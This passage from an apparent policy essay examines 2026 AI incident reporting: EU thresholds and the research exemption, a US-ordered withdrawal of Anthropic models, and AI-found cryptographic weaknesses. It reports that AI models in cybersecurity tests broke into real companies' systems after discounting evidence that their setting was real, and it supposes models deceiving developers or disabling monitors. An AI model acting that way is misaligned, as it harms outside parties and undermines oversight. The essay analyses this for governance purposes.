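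Regulators can respond by regularly lowering the threshold, measuring capability, or both. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses a systemic risk, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could change thresholds immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Both methods reduce the drift but need up-to-date information about what models can do, and much of that information still comes from the companies' own tests.

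### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls the attack inadvertent. It reports that OpenAI published an account on 26 August and admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. The account therefore appeared at least 26 days after the attack. METR, an independent evaluator, has also investigated how the models behaved.

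Other companies then disclosed their own incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but had not tried to hide what they did. British government testers reported a separate case. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

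This sequence has two plausible explanations. The news about Hugging Face may have led other companies to search their records and find incidents they had missed. Or some of them may already have known about their incidents, and decided that silence had become riskier and admission less embarrassing once a competitor had come forward. That would resemble a government reporting an outbreak because it expects WHO to publish anyway.

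Companies report incidents under the European code to the Commission, not the public, so a late public account doesn't prove that a company missed a legal deadline. The code's five-day limit binds only the companies that signed it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

The disclosed cases are probably not typical of all AI incidents. A company that suffers a break-in may notice it and can speak publicly. If a model deceives its developer or disables a monitor inside the developer's own network, nobody outside has any evidence. The absence of reports is therefore much weaker evidence against internal incidents than against break-ins at other companies.

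### Does the EU's research exemption cover the tests?

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the companies had no duty to report the break-ins, because the AI Act exempts research.

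The argument rests on Article 2 of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. The companies were testing their models, and some may have been unreleased. The exemption also has a sensible reason behind it, which is that companies find dangerous behaviour by provoking it in a controlled setting, and they might run fewer tests if they had to report the behaviour each time they provoked it.

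But the same article says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A defender of the companies could answer that the Act defines such testing as deliberate work outside a laboratory or simulation, whereas these models escaped from a simulation by accident. The exclusion also doesn't cover a model that is already on sale. And the Act imposes some duties before release, since a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold.

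The dispute was still open in early December, when Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to begin formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

If the lawyers are right, a company could avoid European reporting rules for as long as it kept a model unreleased, even while thousands of its staff or AI agents used it. The Council of Europe's convention avoids part of this problem because its research exemption ends when a test could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A simpler reporting rule could exempt a test only while its effects stay inside the developer's own systems. Companies would then have to report any escape, but not bad behaviour they provoked in a sealed environment.

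### Nineteen days in June

In the most forceful AI alarm of the year, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July, 19 days later. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this and other interventions amount to a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

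The quick reversal doesn't prove that the order was a false alarm, though it makes it look like one. Officials may have overestimated the danger. They may also have been right, and let the models return once Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Or they may have wanted to show that they could force a withdrawal. All three explanations are consistent with the 19-day timeline. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know what officials had feared in June and what had changed by July. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models.

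Because of this secrecy, if the government orders another withdrawal, other countries and companies won't be able to judge it by the quality of the first. WHO's May 2026 declaration on Ebola was just as quick, but it listed the evidence under each criterion, so other governments could check it.

The case also shows why a step short of withdrawal is useful. In the earlier example, where a missed emergency counted as a loss of 20, a meeting was worthwhile above a 4.8% chance of an emergency. If a needless withdrawal counts as a loss of 10 because customers lose a service they depend on, the threshold for withdrawal is 10/(10 + 20), or 33%. Between 4.8% and 33%, the right response would be to convene the experts and leave the model available in the meantime. Without a procedure for that, officials have to choose between doing nothing and issuing an order that may prove excessive.

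### A warning without published proof

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

It followed a confusing week, which Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reconstruct:

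- On Monday, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical.
- On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to quantum-resistant encryption because of discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately. Eight technology companies supported it. On the same day the NSA and two other government bodies said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
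- By Saturday, cryptocurrencies had plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies had soared. The two AI companies and the White House then issued coordinated statements to calm the public.

On Wednesday, anyone who remembered Monday's news could have concluded that the government was recommending encryption that AI had just broken. The companies did not explain until Saturday that the two findings were unrelated and that the new standards did not share the weaknesses.

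The official warnings also seemed to contradict each other. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the milder statement. Both could be true. An attack that is years from being practical does not endanger today's bank transfers, but an adversary can copy an encrypted state secret now and read it later. Officials would have caused less confusion by estimating separately how serious the threat was and how soon it might arrive, as flu experts recommended after 2009.

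The weaknesses were real. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the companies' statement as a strong sign that cryptography is not about to collapse.

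Under the test-ban treaty, a state that asks for an inspection must give the Executive Council technical evidence. The same rule would be dangerous here, because a proof that an algorithm is weak may also show how to attack it. The companies could be more open in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

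A company can prove some claims without revealing its method. If it says it can forge digital signatures, a sceptic can make up a message and ask the company to forge someone else's signature on it. But this works only for an attack that is already practical. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), from a blog on cryptography, explains that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, while the AES result was much harder to confirm. A computer can check the proof of a theoretical speed-up, but experts still need to see the details to check that the theorem means what its authors think.

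Even a demonstration shows attackers which algorithm to study. Other laboratories with strong models might then find the weakness within weeks. The companies therefore have good reason not to name the algorithms, but without the names, most governments cannot judge how urgently to replace their own systems.

### Confidential checking and its cost in trust

The alternative is to show the evidence to a few bodies that can keep it secret. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which then told the public only that the finding was valid, concerned algorithms in current use and posed no immediate threat. A treaty could formalise this by having a caller give dangerous evidence to a small panel, which would tell the other parties whether the claim was sound and how urgent it was.

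The value of such a check depends on who does it. The British agency works closely with the NSA and learned of the discovery from it, so a government that distrusts one will probably distrust the other. The NSA has been distrusted on this subject before. In 2014 the US standards agency, NIST, withdrew a random-number generator from its guidance after documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

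Suppose that, before any check, a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a claim is true. An honest checker confirms 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, but the government thinks there is a 40% chance that any given checker has political reasons to confirm the claim whatever the evidence.

| Who confirms the claim | Chance that it is true, in the government's view |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% |
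| One checker whom the government fully trusts | 89% |
| One checker it suspects | 49% |
| Two suspect checkers with the same political interests | 50% |
| Two suspect checkers with unrelated interests | 69% |

A second opinion from an ally of the first checker adds almost nothing, while one from an unconnected country adds 20 percentage points. A panel should therefore include members from rival blocs. This may be impossible for cryptography until everyone has replaced the weak systems, because a rival's experts would learn how to read other members' secrets. The objection would be weaker for a test that showed an AI model escaping control, because all the members would have reason to want the problem fixed.

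Larger panels are also more likely to leak. If each member has a 2% chance of letting the evidence out, the risk is about 4% with two members and about 18% with ten. People who know a secret of this kind could profit from it, given how far prices moved in the first week of December.

A company can be held partly accountable later if it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its evidence on the day of the warning. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the document, but once the danger has passed, the company can release the document and anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed. A company that had bluffed couldn't produce a matching proof. The joint statement doesn't mention this step or give a date for publishing the findings. The method would also need a fingerprint algorithm that the new attacks don't weaken.

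### Do the companies warn in their own interest?

A sceptic might see such warnings as advertising, since they suggest that a company's model is good enough to find flaws that the world's cryptographers missed. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and Axios describes them as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. In August, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that the two had joined Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in warning organisations that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some of the signatories sell products that protect against such attacks.

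The Rupture Brief argues that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The companies help decide what the public learns and when. In their statement, the companies also used the findings to argue against slowing legitimate research, including their own, on the grounds that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway.

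However, a motive alone doesn't make a warning false. The British agency, which had no shares to sell, confirmed the discovery. The companies also played down the danger and didn't name the models or the algorithms, so the warning was poor advertising. Warnings can also cost a company money. OpenAI held back some of Astra's capabilities from most customers, and a government that believes a model is dangerous may order the company to withdraw it.

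These replies are strongest for the cryptography finding, where an outside body examined a specific claim. They are weaker for general predictions such as the August letter, which nobody could verify when it appeared. Calming statements can also be self-interested, because a company about to sell shares wants investors to think its models are powerful but under control. A check for exaggerated claims of danger should therefore also cover exaggerated claims of safety. The weapons treaties' penalties for callers would not do this, because they apply only to accusations that go too far.
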